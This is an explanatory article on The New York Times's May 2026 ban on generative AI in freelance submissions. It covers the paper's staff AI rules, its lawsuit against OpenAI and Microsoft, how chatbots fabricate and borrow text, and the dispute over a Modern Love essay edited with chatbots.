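# The New York Times's Ban on Generative AI in Freelance Work

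## The Times, its freelancers and its AI rules before 2026

On 12 May 2026 The New York Times reminded its freelancers by email that whatever they submit must be human work, free of text or images that generative AI has produced, modified or enhanced. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Midjourney, that produces new text, images, audio or code from patterns in its training data. In *New York Times Issues Stern Warning to Its Freelance Writers*, Dupré lists three problems that came before the email that spring: a personal essay that a freelancer had edited with chatbots, a freelancer's book review that turned out to contain plagiarism, and a news article by the paper's own Canada bureau chief with a quotation that an AI tool had fabricated.

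### Freelancers and the ethics handbook

A freelancer is a writer, photographer, illustrator or other contributor whom the Times pays by the piece or the assignment but does not employ. The term covers both a photographer who shoots for the paper every month and someone who sells it a single essay.

The freelance contract binds these people to the paper's rules. Pugliese printed the May 2026 email in full in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*, and most of it has nothing to do with AI. Susan Wessling, the paper's standards editor, tells contributors that their contract requires them to comply with the Times's policy on Ethical Journalism, the handbook on how its journalists must behave. Chapter 7 holds the provisions for outside contributors, though Wessling asks them to read the whole document. Among the rules she highlights, freelancers should avoid free travel and discounted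 products, even from companies with no direct link to a Times assignment. They should not hide ties to the people they write about, or lobby on the subjects they cover. Strident partisanship on social media can also count against them.

The only penalty the email names, in its section on social media, is that editors may decide not to offer a contributor any more work. A newspaper cannot easily do much more to someone it does not employ.

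Wessling says freelancers must follow the handbook because readers "do not distinguish between freelancers and staff journalists at The Times". This is plausible, since freelance and staff articles appear under the same masthead, and a reader who finds a false sentence in either will blame the Times. Wessling adds that people often take freelancers for "Times journalists" even when they are working for somebody else, especially if their social-media profiles mention the paper. The argument predates 2026. Splinter's *The New York Times Demands Its Freelancers Follow Its Bad Social Media* quotes an earlier reminder with nearly the same sentences about readers and the contract, so this part of the email was stock text.

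Pugliese took the message to mean that freelancers must observe the same restrictions as staff. That is roughly right for free trips and political donations, but not for AI. The Times told Dupré that its in-house journalists have separate AI guidelines.

### How chatbots produce false and borrowed sentences

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which calculates how likely each word or word fragment is to come next in a stretch of text. The software picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the end, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A three-paragraph answer takes several hundred repetitions. Developers train the model by running it over an enormous quantity of writing and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually came next. Further training on examples and ratings of good answers gets the model to respond to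 a request instead of only continuing a document.

No step in that loop checks whether a sentence is true. When thousands of documents repeat a fact, the true word is also the likely word, so a chatbot will hardly ever get the capital of Canada wrong. But a remark that a politician made to reporters one afternoon may appear in two of the training documents, or in none. The likely next words then form something the politician might well have said. Because news articles are full of attributed quotations, the made-up remark can appear in quotation marks with the politician's name attached. It reads as smoothly as a real one because the model learned grammar and newspaper style from all of its training data, even though almost none of that data covered that afternoon. Developers also train their models to say "I don't know" when they lack the information, with partial success.

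The Times's publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, called AI "not just wrong, but confidently wrong" in *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how)*, a 2026 speech to news executives in Marseille. He cited European Broadcasting Union research that found leading AI assistants significantly misrepresented the news in nearly half of their answers. Sulzberger is suing several AI companies and had reason to choose an unflattering number. Assistants have also improved quickly, so the rate is not a reliable measure of the newest ones, though it is harder to dispute that their errors are fluent.

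A chatbot runs the same loop when someone asks it only to tidy a paragraph. Unlike a spelling checker, which changes only the misspelt words, it generates the whole paragraph again using the old version as input. Any sentence may come back with a stock phrase or a slightly different claim.

Web search gives the model better facts to work from, but it opens a way for other people's prose to get in. When a chatbot searches, the software turns the request into a query, fetches some pages, and places their text in front of the model together with the user's question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model then writes its answer, word by likely word, with those pages in view. Phrases that are already on the page become very likely next words. So a critic who asks for help with a review of a novel may get back a paragraph containing another critic's sentences, and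 unless the chatbot marks them as quotations, nothing on the screen will look borrowed. (A model can also reproduce passages from its training data without any search, mostly passages that occurred there many times.)

### The lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft

The Times's own lawsuit concerns whether AI companies may copy articles in these ways. In December 2023 the paper sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft in federal court in New York, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles without permission to build their models. It asked for "billions of dollars in statutory and actual damages", according to Nieman Lab's *The New York Times will let reporters use AI tools* (2025). Other news publishers have cases in the same litigation. The Times later also sued the AI search company Perplexity. By the time of the Marseille speech, Sulzberger put the cost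 of litigation at more than $20 million.

The defence is fair use, the doctrine in American copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors, including whether the new use transforms the original and whether it damages the original's market. Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use* reports Microsoft's argument that training a model on books and news articles qualifies. Microsoft has asked for summary judgment, a decision a judge can make without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. The publishers replied on 23 October 2026 with a 76-page brief. They argue, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), that neither the training nor the retrieval of articles for answers is fair use, and that they never gave an implied licence for either.

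Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the judge had not ruled as of 2 November 2026. By then the publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works. OpenAI had just published excerpts from 20 briefs supporting its side, including one from the United States government, and accused the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday". Rijo points out that OpenAI's selection left out all filings in support of the publishers, as well as one from the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, which had asked to file a brief for neither party. Wikimedia argues that training was probably lawful, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. One possible reason to separate the two is that in retrieval the model has the article itself in its input as it writes.

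The suit may also help explain one part of the freelance rule, the instruction in the May 2026 email that contributors keep their Times drafts out of AI tools altogether. The email gives no reason for this, but a company suing over the copying of its articles has an obvious interest in not handing over unpublished ones.

### The principles of 2024 and the staff tools of 2025

While the lawyers were at work, the newsroom was preparing to use generative AI. On 14 March 2024 it adopted a short set of principles, which Sam Dolnick, a deputy managing editor, and Zach Seward, the editorial director for AI initiatives, issued. InPublishing's *NYT issues guidance on its A.I. principles* reproduces the text. The principles describe AI as a tool in service of the paper's mission, useful for things like translation and audio versions of articles. They also say that if the Times makes substantial use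 of generative AI, it should tell readers and explain how human oversight reduces the risk of bias or error.

The firmest passage concerns human review. Any newsroom use of generative AI "must begin with factual information vetted by our journalists", and editors must review the output. Taken literally, this means a reporter could give a chatbot a checked set of documents to summarise, but could not ask it what a politician had said last week and print the answer. However, the text names no products and lists no forbidden tasks, so journalists had to work out for themselves how it applied to a particular task or tool.

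In May 2024 the Times announced a small group of journalists, designers and machine-learning specialists to try out generative AI, as Futurism later recounted. More detailed rules came in February 2025. Semafor's *New York Times goes all-in on internal AI tools* (2025) described internal messages in which the Times opened AI training to the newsroom and approved products for editorial and product staff, including GitHub Copilot for programming, Google's Vertex AI and NotebookLM, some Amazon products, and the paper's own ChatExplorer. Staff could also use OpenAI's models through a business account, though not through ChatGPT and only with the legal department's approval. The Times also introduced Echo, an in-house tool, then in beta, that summarizes Times articles, briefings and interactives.

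The guidelines encouraged staff to use the tools for search headlines, summaries, social-media posts, news quizzes and research. They could brainstorm, ask for suggested edits, and put questions to their own documents. A training video proposed asking AI for questions to put to the head of a start-up in an interview. Staff were not to:

- draft an article with AI, or significantly revise one;
- enter other people's copyrighted material, above all confidential information from sources;
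- use AI to get round a paywall;
- publish machine-made images or video, except to demonstrate the technology and with a label.

The company also warned that careless use of unapproved tools could waive its legal right to protect sources and notes.

The first of those prohibitions is unclear about what counts as significant revision. One of the sample prompts in the training documents asked the tool to revise a paragraph "to make it tighter", so that much was evidently acceptable. Semafor's account gives no sign that the guidelines specified how many paragraphs a staff journalist could tighten this way before the revision became significant.

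Joshua Benton, writing for Nieman Lab the next day, was amused that the company had approved products from the two firms it was suing. Benton noted that using OpenAI's models indirectly does not change what OpenAI trained them on. Still, Benton thought the approved uses were fine for journalism because a journalist would judge the output before anything reached readers. Some employees were less keen, telling Semafor that colleagues might hold back from using the tools for fear of laziness, dull headlines and inaccurate results.

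By the end of 2025, the Times was using AI tools for much more than headlines. *Inside The New York Times's A.I. toolkit* (Nguyen, 2025) describes them from within the paper's AI team. Echo now let any Times journalist summarise, transform or extract information from anything the Times owned, using a single prompt across many articles at once. Cheatsheet, a spreadsheet-like program, ran chains of AI tasks over large sets of records, such as extracting and then translating the text of social-media posts about protests in Turkey. It labelled every column that AI had filled in, as a warning to check it. The team also built Stet, which scored summaries against a list of qualities that editors had agreed on and sent a random sample to human editors for review. Nguyen states flatly that the Times does not use AI to write articles. Nguyen is a staff member describing the team's own products, so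 the account is good evidence of what the tools were for but weaker evidence of how carefully reporters on deadline used them.

### The staff rules since then

The rules of February 2025 seem to have stayed in force, at least in outline. Axios' *NYT union tells management its AI standards are "woefully inadequate"* (2026) reports that in late February 2026 management offered the Times Guild, the union of about 1,500 employees, contract language that tied AI use to the paper's "current best-in-class guidelines and standards" and kept the freedom to revise them. Marc Lacey, a managing editor, defended that freedom in April, arguing that AI changes too fast to write prohibitions into a contract that will last for years (TheWrap, *New York Times Guild Slams Paper’s AI Policies as ‘Woefully Inadequate’*). The old contract had lapsed on 28 February, and *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary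 Gala* (Katz, 2026) reports that the two sides were still in dispute over AI in September.

In late July 2026 the Times combined archive search, stylebook checks, document analysis and help with public-records requests in one program, News Agent. The details come from Abu-Fadel (2026), *New York Times folds newsroom AI agents into one tool*, an article that its publisher drafted with AI and then had people edit. Journalists must complete training in legal standards before they get access. News Agent does not write stories. It grew out of a system for searching the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein. Between February and mid-June, more than 100 Times journalists asked that system about 4,500 questions. They were told to treat its output as fallible and check every finding against the original documents, and many of its leads failed that check.

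A test that began in summer 2026 is harder to reconcile with the 2024 principles. *New York Times tests out AI-generated search summaries* (Tani, 2026) reported in August that a small share of visitors to the Times's site were seeing AI summaries of its reporting on a new search page, with no journalist or editor between the software and the reader. A Times spokesperson called it an experimental feature for better search. Jim Luttrell, who chairs the Guild's unit at the paper, called the AI policy "meaningless" because management can change or break it as it likes. Luttrell has a case on the wording, because the principles require editors to review the results of any newsroom use. The company could answer that the summaries draw only on articles its editors have already reviewed, but a summary of an accurate article can still be inaccurate.

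## The email of 12 May 2026 and the policy it restated

Freelancers don't have access to Echo or News Agent, and they may not use software to tighten a paragraph. The May 2026 email, which went to everyone in the Times's freelance database, gives their AI rules in a short passage near the top and links to a longer document, the Newsroom and Opinion Policy on Freelancers' Use of Generative A.I. Tools. Wessling told contributors that the email described the policy only in part and that they should read all of it.

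Outsiders have had to piece that policy together. The Times shared it in a format that stops readers from selecting the text, so Pugliese posted screenshots, and Dupré quoted several of the main sentences. The email and those quotations answer most everyday questions about what a freelancer may do, but they leave open a few that matter a good deal to reporters, such as whether they may use software to transcribe an interview.

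### What a submission may contain

Wessling's first requirement is that all writing and visuals be "the product of human creativity and craft" and that a submission consist solely of the contributor's own reporting, writing and other work. An essay ghost-written by a friend would be human work but not the contributor's own, as would a paragraph that a critic copied by hand from another newspaper. The requirement therefore forbids plagiarism even when no AI is involved. Taken literally, it would also forbid a contributor from letting a spouse rewrite the last paragraph, though the Times probably does not intend that.

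The output rule comes next and covers what may be in the finished piece. Freelancers must not submit anything containing content "generated, modified or enhanced" by generative AI. "Generated" is easy to apply, since it covers sentences a chatbot wrote and pictures an image generator made. "Modified" covers text that a person wrote and software then changed. Wessling sets no minimum, so one reworded sentence in a 1,600-word essay is enough to break the rule.

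Photographers use the word "enhanced" more than writers do. Many programs can sharpen a blurred face or remove grain from a night shot, and those that do so with generative AI add detail the camera never recorded. The user cannot always tell when this has happened. The Times had this concern in November 2026 when it told contributing photographers to avoid a new version of Photoshop, according to Editor and Publisher's *New York Times tells photographers to avoid latest Photoshop over AI concerns*.

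The output rule leaves a gap because a writer could ask a chatbot for a draft and then replace every sentence. The finished article might contain no generated text, but its argument and structure would still come from the chatbot. The freelancer policy closes this gap by also regulating how freelancers work, barring them from using generative AI to help "write any part of a story".

### The forbidden verbs

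The policy then specifies what counts as help, strictly prohibiting the use of the tools to "create, draft, guide, clean up, edit, improve, or rephrase your writing".

"Create" and "draft" cover a writer who has AI produce a draft and then replaces every sentence. "Edit", "improve" and "rephrase" apply to existing text, and they overlap so much that it is hard to think of a request that would fall under only one. "Clean up" covers the smallest changes, presumably including fixes to commas, typos and repeated words. The 2025 training documents for Times staff included a sample prompt for tightening a paragraph. A freelancer who used the same prompt would break at least three of the prohibitions.

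"Guide" is the hardest of the verbs to interpret. With the others, software produces words and some of them end up in the text, but guidance can consist of advice that the writer follows. Kate Gilgan, who wrote the disputed Modern Love essay, described something like this to Dupré in *We Talked to a Writer Accused of Publishing An AI-Generated Essay*. A chatbot told Gilgan to focus on a tight story arc, and Gilgan then rewrote the piece. A writer could follow such advice without including any machine-made sentences in the essay. "Guide" most naturally describes this kind of help, but it could describe almost any useful conversation with a chatbot, including the brainstorming that the Times allows.

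All of these verbs apply to "your writing". The sentence does not mention the many other parts of reporting, such as finding people to interview, reading documents and checking dates.

### The products on the list

The policy's list of products partly fills that gap. It names chatbots "like Gemini, Claude, ChatGPT and Perplexity", image generators such as Adobe Firefly, DALL-E and Midjourney, and AI search products such as Google AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of many Google search results. People don't usually use search engines for help with their prose, so the Times evidently meant the policy to cover research too.

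The word "like" shows that the named products are examples, so the policy also covers tools the quoted sentence leaves out, such as Microsoft's Copilot. The list includes products from two companies the Times is suing, OpenAI (ChatGPT and DALL-E) and Perplexity, along with others from Google, Anthropic, Adobe and Midjourney, which it is not suing.

Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026) wrongly says that the email itself listed these products. The names are in the linked policy. The error is small, but it matters in practice because a contributor who read only the email would see no product names. That contributor would surely think of ChatGPT but could easily overlook the box above the search results.

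### What a freelancer may put into a tool

The input rule covers what a contributor enters into an AI tool, regardless of the output. Wessling says freelancers must not submit material "that has been input into these tools". Wessling also says they should not enter any material they intend to use for their Times work, "or any other copyright-protected material", whether draft or published.

A writer can break the input rule while keeping the output rule. Suppose a writer pastes a finished essay into Claude, asks whether it is too long, and changes nothing after Claude says the length is fine. A human wrote every word, but the writer may no longer submit the essay because it was entered into a chatbot. A writer can also break only the output rule, by giving a chatbot the prompt "900 words on tipping in restaurants", with no notes or draft, and submitting the result. The prompt contains no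 protected material, but the chatbot wrote every sentence of the submission.

The ban on submitting such material has no time limit. If someone ran an essay through ChatGPT for a writing class in 2024, the ban, read literally, stops them from selling it to the Times in 2026. It is unclear how much rewriting would turn the essay into new material.

The other form of the rule is even broader. Materials for Times work must include recordings, notes, photographs and documents, even public ones. A freelancer who plans to cite a federal agency's report in a Times article should therefore keep it out of a chatbot, even though American copyright law does not protect the report. The phrase about other copyright-protected material is not expressly limited to material connected with the Times. Copyright attaches to nearly any original text as soon as somebody writes it down, so the sentence, read strictly,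 would stop a Times freelancer from pasting a long email into Gemini while working for a different client. Although Wessling did not write this, the Times probably means only material connected with its own assignments.

The two rules also differ in force. Contributors "must not" submit a draft that has been through a tool, but they "should not" enter their materials into one. The difference hardly matters for a draft, since the stricter rule covers it anyway. Interview notes never reach an editor as a submission, so only the weaker rule covers them.

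### Possible reasons for the input rule

Wessling does not explain why the rule exists, so any account of its purpose is an inference.

Confidentiality is an obvious possible reason for the rule. Text typed into a chatbot goes to a company's servers, and depending on the product and settings, the company may store it, let employees review it or train a later model on it. A freelancer's notes may name a source who was promised anonymity. The 2025 staff rules, which Semafor reported, included a warning about confidential information from sources. The risk is if anything greater with freelancers, who probably use personal accounts that lack any terms the Times has negotiated for its own. But confidentiality cannot explain why the rule covers published articles, since their contents are already public.

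Copyright can explain the rule against putting copyrighted articles into AI tools. The Times's terms of service allow readers only personal, non-commercial use of its content, which does not include training an AI system, according to the passage Bailey quotes in *The New York Times Prohibits AI Vendors from Devouring Its Content*. A contributor who pastes a Times article into a chatbot may be handing over content that those terms withhold from AI training. The Times is also suing OpenAI and Microsoft, and a publisher that tells a court it never licensed its articles for AI would not want its own contributors putting them into AI tools. It would look no better if they put in other publishers' articles, which may be why the rule covers all copyrighted material and not only the paper's own.

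The output rule also relates to another copyright concern. The law firm Reed Smith notes that when AI helps prepare news copy, copyright may not cover the parts the AI generated. The publisher could still take action against someone who copied the whole article, but might have trouble if someone copied only those parts. A newspaper therefore has a reason to want sentences written by people. The concern doesn't justify forbidding a writer from asking a chatbot whether an essay is too long, because the question alone does not weaken anyone's rights in the essay.

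The input rule may also have a more mundane explanation. A chatbot cannot tidy a paragraph without regenerating it, so the safest way to prevent machine editing is to bar writers from putting their drafts into a chatbot at all. The book reviewer whose piece repeated sentences from The Guardian said the trouble began when he used an AI editing tool on a draft he had written himself. Following the input rule would have prevented this.

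Confidentiality seems the best explanation for notes and recordings, and this practical point for drafts. Only copyright accounts for published work.

### Brainstorming and reporting on AI

Freelancers may still use generative AI "in limited ways". Wessling gives two examples, but she introduces them with "including", so the full policy may permit others.

Freelancers may use generative AI for two purposes. The first is high-level brainstorming, provided they do not enter any of the materials that the input rule covers. The second is reporting on the tools themselves, with prior written approval from the Times. A journalist writing about companion chatbots, for example, has to talk to one and can hardly describe the conversation without quoting it. Approval to use the tool presumably includes approval to print some of its output, although the email does not address this or specify who at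 the Times grants approval.

The word "prior" suits an assignment better than a personal essay. The current call for submissions to Modern Love, reposted on a blog that June by Gassman (2026) in *Call for Submissions*, lists technology among its suggested subjects. Someone might well send in a true story about falling in love with a chatbot. If the essay quotes the chatbot's messages, it contains AI-generated content, which the call bans with no exception for essays about AI. The writer could not easily have obtained written permission beforehand, since the conversations took place before there was an essay or an editor to ask.

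### Grammar checkers, transcripts and other hard cases

A freelancer who asks ChatGPT to fix only the commas in a draft clearly breaks the rules, because the draft has gone into the tool and the tool has edited it. A traditional spelling checker compares each word with a dictionary and generates nothing, so a policy on generative AI should not cover it. Modern grammar software is harder to classify. One program may underline a wrong verb ending and also offer to rewrite the sentence, and the writer may not know whether a language model produced the underline too. Accepting the rewrite would break the output rule. Whether the writer can leave the program running to catch typos depends on how the policy defines a generative tool, and neither the email nor Dupré's quotations contain a definition. The Seismological Society of America, whose journals discourage AI-made text, has a short one, which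 states that "AI tool" excludes the spelling, grammar and referencing tools in word-processing software.

Transcription probably affects more reporters. Columbia Journalism Review suggests that interview transcription, grammar suggestions and document review may be more common in newsrooms than "generative uses". That comparison puts transcription outside the generative category, but some speech-recognition programs generate the transcript a word fragment at a time, picking whatever is likely given the sound, and occasionally add a phrase nobody spoke.

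The recording is certainly material for a Times article, so uploading it to a general chatbot breaks the input rule. The known text of the email doesn't specify whether the rule also covers dedicated transcription services. If the Times regards such a service as a generative tool, the freelancer should not upload the recording. Otherwise, the AI passage in the email doesn't prohibit using the service for a plain transcript. Many of these services also offer a summary of the conversation, which clearly uses generative AI. Typing out the interview by hand complies with the rule but can take an afternoon.

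Translation raises the same problem of definition. A freelancer in Ankara who pastes a Turkish court ruling into Claude for use in a Times story breaks the input rule, and printing the translation would break the output rule too. It is less clear whether the rules cover programs that only translate, such as Google Translate. These programs generate new text, but few people have them in mind when they talk about generative AI, and the quoted passages do not mention translation. The careful course is to have a person translate anything that will appear in print. A freelancer might also want to run forty documents through a translation program to find the two worth paying a translator for. Whether that is allowed depends on the rest of the policy, or on an editor's answer. Staff can do this sort of thing in bulk with Cheatsheet.

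The policy names Google AI Overviews but only partly settles what a freelancer may do with a fact that appears in one. Copying the summary's wording into an article breaks the output rule. Taking a date from the summary without checking it elsewhere is hard to reconcile with the demand for original reporting, or with the policy's listing Overviews alongside ChatGPT. But Google shows these summaries to people who never asked for them. Suppose the Overview says a bridge opened in 1932, and the writer clicks through to the city's records and takes the year from there. The article then contains nothing made by AI, and the writer typed only a question. The quoted text neither permits nor forbids this.

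For opinion pieces, the editing process would send the writer to the records anyway. Under *New York Times Opinion Guest Essays*, the paper's guidelines for outside opinion writers, editors ask for an annotated copy of each accepted essay with a source for every factual assertion. They prefer primary sources, which do not include AI summaries.

Asking a chatbot for story angles is the only case the Times has addressed almost directly. A freelancer may ask "What is under-reported about city water systems?" because the question is high-level brainstorming and contains no material. Pasting in notes from an interview with a water engineer and asking for the best angle breaks the input rule. Cases in between are less clear. A writer who likes one of the suggested angles might ask for five questions to put to the engineer, then for a sensible order in which to tell the story, and by that point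 the chatbot is guiding the writing. No published sentence from the policy marks where brainstorming ends. An illustrator who asks Midjourney for rough compositions and then draws by hand faces a similar problem. This may count as brainstorming, or the finished drawing may contain too much of the machine's picture to be the illustrator's original work.

Wessling advises freelancers to ask the Times editor, art director or producer on the job before doing anything they are unsure about. This works for a photographer on assignment but does not help much with an unsolicited essay for Modern Love, which tries to answer submissions within three or four months.

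### Penalties

Wessling threatens the loss of future work only over social media, not over AI, and the parts of the policy that Dupré quotes include no penalty. The Times can still stop giving work to any contributor, and it had done so over AI a few weeks earlier, when it dropped the book reviewer. A spokesperson told TheWrap, for its article *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use*, that the reviewer, who had written six reviews since 2021, would not write for the paper again. The guidelines for guest essays set a milder penalty, under which editors take a writer's past errors into account when they consider later work.

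The email does not establish that the freelance contract covers the AI policy, though the contract may well do so. Wessling writes that the contract "requires" compliance with the handbook on ethical journalism, but that the Times "expects" freelancers to follow the AI policy.

The handbook is also more permissive about AI. Its conditions, which Dupré quotes in *New York Times Accused of Running AI-Generated Article* (March 2026), are much the same as those in the 2024 principles: human oversight and clear labels on substantial use. A freelancer who had read the handbook but not the policy might reasonably conclude that careful, labelled use was allowed, though the later and more specific ban would presumably take precedence.

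### A new ban or a reminder

Wessling called the email a "periodic reminder" of newsroom ethics policies and described the AI policy as already "formalized", though some headlines presented the email as a new ban. The earlier reminder that Splinter quoted shows that the Times sends these messages from time to time.

Dupré asked the Times whether such reminders were normal and whether this one was related to the recent scandals. The paper replied that "we regularly provide updated guidance to freelancers" and that in this case it wanted to be clear about its policies on AI. This answered the first question but not the second. The phrase "updated guidance" is also slightly unclear, because an update could contain something new and a reminder should not. Pugliese took the email as an attempt to prevent further incidents, which is easy to believe because the correction about the false quotation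 had appeared only the week before. Even if the reminder was routine, the Times could have chosen to send it that week and to put AI at the top.

The paper's general stance was older than May. At the end of March, in a statement on the book review, its spokesperson told TheWrap that relying on AI and including another writer's unattributed work was a serious violation "for staff journalists and freelance writers alike". But the statement mentioned AI use together with plagiarism, so an honest freelancer could not tell from it which uses of AI were prohibited. Earlier in March, when Dupré asked about the Modern Love essay, the paper pointed to its AI policy and the handbook. Dupré's report mentions no separate ban for freelancers. The Times may not have had one yet, or may not have wanted to publicly judge a contributor by it.

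The Times added a sentence about generative AI to its submission instructions for Modern Love between November 2023 and June 2026. Qwoted's *Personal Essays (Love, Relationships)* (2023) reproduces the column's call for submissions from that November, which does not mention AI. The version that Gassman reposted on 20 June 2026 is otherwise almost the same, including the advice about pseudonyms and the months when the inbox is closed. The new sentence, in nearly the words of the email, tells writers not to submit anything that has been through a generative AI tool or contains content that one has generated, modified or enhanced. Gassman's copy dates from after the email, so it cannot show that the sentence was there before. As of July 2026, the guidelines for guest essays still did not mention AI and only told writers to comply with the policies on ethical journalism, even though the freelancer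 policy has "Opinion" in its name.

The email restated an existing policy, though many contributors may not have heard of it before. The date the Times adopted the policy is not public, so it is impossible to tell whether the input rule was in force when the drafts of Gilgan's essay, which ran in the autumn of 2025, were run through the chatbots.

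## The Modern Love essay edited with chatbots

Kate Gilgan's essay "I Was Deemed Unfit to Be a Mother" ran in the autumn of 2025 in Modern Love, the Times's column of true stories about relationships. Gilgan, who lives in Saskatchewan, wrote about losing custody of her young son at the height of her alcoholism. The dispute is over how much of the writing is her own. Of the three problems that came before the May 2026 email, this is the only one in which nobody has reported a false fact or a plagiarized sentence.

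Sources give different months for the essay's publication. Dupré gave November in a first report and October in a later interview with Gilgan. Landymore, in *Study*, and Defector's *Why Would You Ask AI To Tell The Story* also give November, so November is more likely. Both months could be right if the essay went online at the end of October and appeared in print a few days later.

### The accusation

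On a Sunday in March 2026, the writer Becky Tuch, of Lit Mag News, posted a screenshot of part of the essay on X. She wrote that she did not want to accuse anyone falsely, but that the passage "reads EXACTLY like AI slop". She based her suspicion on the style, and other people posted results from AI detectors that supported it.

Vauhini Vara wrote about the affair for The Atlantic that week. RealClearBooks' *How AI Is Creeping Into The New York Times* reproduces the opening of her article, which includes the most suspicious words, describing what the son felt about his mother at one point: "Not hate. Not anger. Just the flat finality of a heart" too worn out to go on.

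The sentence rules out two feelings to arrive at a third. Chatbots often do this, and a 2025 guide by Wikipedia editors lists it as a sign of AI writing. Gilgan does it again a few lines later, when she says she didn't give up but "shifted". Dupré also points to the rule of three, or grouping things in threes, which language models overuse. In the passage Tuch posted, for example, Gilgan stops trying to prove her love with court documents, supervised visits and legal bills.

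Vagueness is another common complaint about chatbot prose, and Livingstone, in *AI in The New York Times “Modern Love” Column*, found plenty of it in the essay. Gilgan writes that she began showing up for her son in "quiet, invisible ways" but never quite explains them. Livingstone, who writes personal essays herself, thought the best parts were the specific ones, such as the Franklin the Turtle books Gilgan used to read to her son, which a chatbot could not have known about unless she had mentioned them.

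None of these features proves that a writer used a chatbot, because people used all of them long before language models existed, and the models learned them from people. The strength of a feature as evidence depends on how often it appears in essays written without a chatbot. Suppose a magazine receives 1,000 essays, 100 of which the writers polished with a chatbot. If 60 of those 100 use the "not this, but that" construction, and so do 180 of the other 900, an editor who accused the writers of all 240 would be wrong three times out of four. These numbers are invented, and an experienced reader considers several habits at once, which makes mistakes less likely. But nobody who accused Gilgan offered real numbers.

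An unusually high share of the AI-sounding prose in Modern Love could have an innocent explanation. The writer Ann Bauer replied to Tuch that the column has had one editor for about two decades and that "this is what he sounds like". Bauer had worked with him and recognised the style, but allowed that AI might be responsible too. If Bauer is right about the editor, he may have introduced some of the suspicious rhythm after the Times accepted the essay.

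It could also have come from chatbots without Gilgan copying anything. Landymore thinks someone who constantly consults a chatbot will inevitably pick up its style. Requarth (2026) similarly writes in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* that people in general are absorbing the language patterns of the models they read. The more they do so, the less anyone can infer from those patterns. Gilgan told Dupré that she had reread her earlier pieces and wondered whether AI had changed her voice. She decided that it hadn't, and that her writing had simply matured since she was first published in 2017.

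After Gilgan admitted to using chatbots, Dupré concluded that readers had been right to be suspicious. They were right that software had played a part, but the post had suggested that AI wrote the passage, which nobody has established. One partly correct guess is also poor evidence that readers can spot AI, since writers who used none have nothing to confess and usually can't prove they didn't use it. Dennis Hogan, an editor at Public Books, called accusations without evidence "a pretty bad road to go down". The editor of the literary magazine EPOCH expects AI text to appear in the magazine again because the staff can't identify it.

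### What Gilgan asked the chatbots

Gilgan does not use X and learned of the row from journalists. She told Vara that she had not pasted in any language from an AI model but did use AI "as a tool", for "inspiration and guidance and correction". According to Vara's article, as quoted by Livingstone, the tools included ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, while Dupré lists all of these except Gemini. Gilgan may not remember exactly which ones she used, since she told Dupré that she homeschools her children, laptops are always open around the house, and she used whichever chatbot was on the nearest one.

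About 15 years ago, Gilgan tried to write a memoir about the custody battle but dropped it because it was "so full of self-pity". She later turned the story into a novel and finished a first draft about a year before the April 2026 interview. The essay came out of the novel, and she hoped a Modern Love byline would help her find a publisher for the book.

She started by researching what Dan Jones, the column's editor, looks for. Instead of reading other people's articles about this, she told a chatbot to gather all the information on the internet and "help me get this essay published in the Times".

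She then used the chatbots as what she called a "first reader", running her drafts through them repeatedly. When one told her that she needed a tight story arc, she rearranged parts of the essay. According to Vara, she also asked for help in keeping a paragraph on topic and sticking to a theme. At other times she asked whether a passage sounded too histrionic, or whether she was just making a case that her ex-husband was the only problem. She had asked her Alcoholics Anonymous sponsor similar questions throughout the writing, and she said that having a chatbot was almost like having the sponsor on her phone at all times.

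It is less clear whether the chatbots also reworded her sentences. Gilgan told Dupré that "AI wasn't used to generate that content". But she then explained that an editor will realistically rewrite a sentence or two, rephrase, and substitute synonyms, without inventing a whole sentence, and added, "And it was the same with this." Taken literally, this means that AI rephrased some of her sentences. That could be consistent with her denial about pasting if she read a suggested wording and typed her own version, in which case some of the phrasing in the essay may still be a chatbot's. Everything known about her method comes from her own description, and Dupré cites no chat logs or early drafts in the interview that could confirm it.

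The Times has said very little about the essay. When Dupré asked in March, a spokesperson replied that journalism at the paper "is inherently a human endeavor", that this would not change, and that the newsroom was constantly assessing its best practices as technology evolved. The spokesperson did not say whether Gilgan had broken a rule. Dupré's reports don't mention an editors' note on the essay or any penalty for Gilgan, although the paper publicly dropped its book reviewer within weeks.

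### Her uses under the May 2026 wording

Gilgan finished the draft of the novel around the spring of 2025 and the essay came out that autumn, so she probably submitted the essay in between. The start date of the freelancer policy is not public, so there is no basis for saying that she broke it. Comparing her methods with the policy's wording is still useful, because many other writers must work the same way.

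Gilgan's most defensible use of chatbots was researching the column's preferences. Asking what Modern Love editors like, without entering any part of the essay, is close to the high-level brainstorming that the Times permits. But Gilgan wanted the answer to shape a particular piece, and the policy forbids using the tools to "guide" writing. A reasonable editor would probably allow a question that a writer could have typed into an ordinary search engine, although the policy's mention of Google AI Overviews leaves some doubt about that.

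The advice on structure is easier to judge. It is guidance, and it also falls under "edit", since most of an editor's job is deciding what the story is and in what order to tell it. Gilgan did all the rewriting herself, but that would make no difference. She had also put her drafts into the chatbots to get the advice, which the input rule forbids regardless of what the chatbots produce.

Her questions about tone would break the rule for the same reasons, even when she changed nothing in response. The rule looks strict here, because a writer could read a paragraph to an A.A. sponsor and take every suggestion without breaking the AI rules.

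The policy's terms "rephrase", "improve" and "clean up" are meant to stop writers from using AI to reword their text. If Gilgan accepted even one altered sentence, the finished essay contained text that AI had modified. Her main defence, that she never copied and pasted, would not help her under any of these terms, because the policy is not limited to pasted text.

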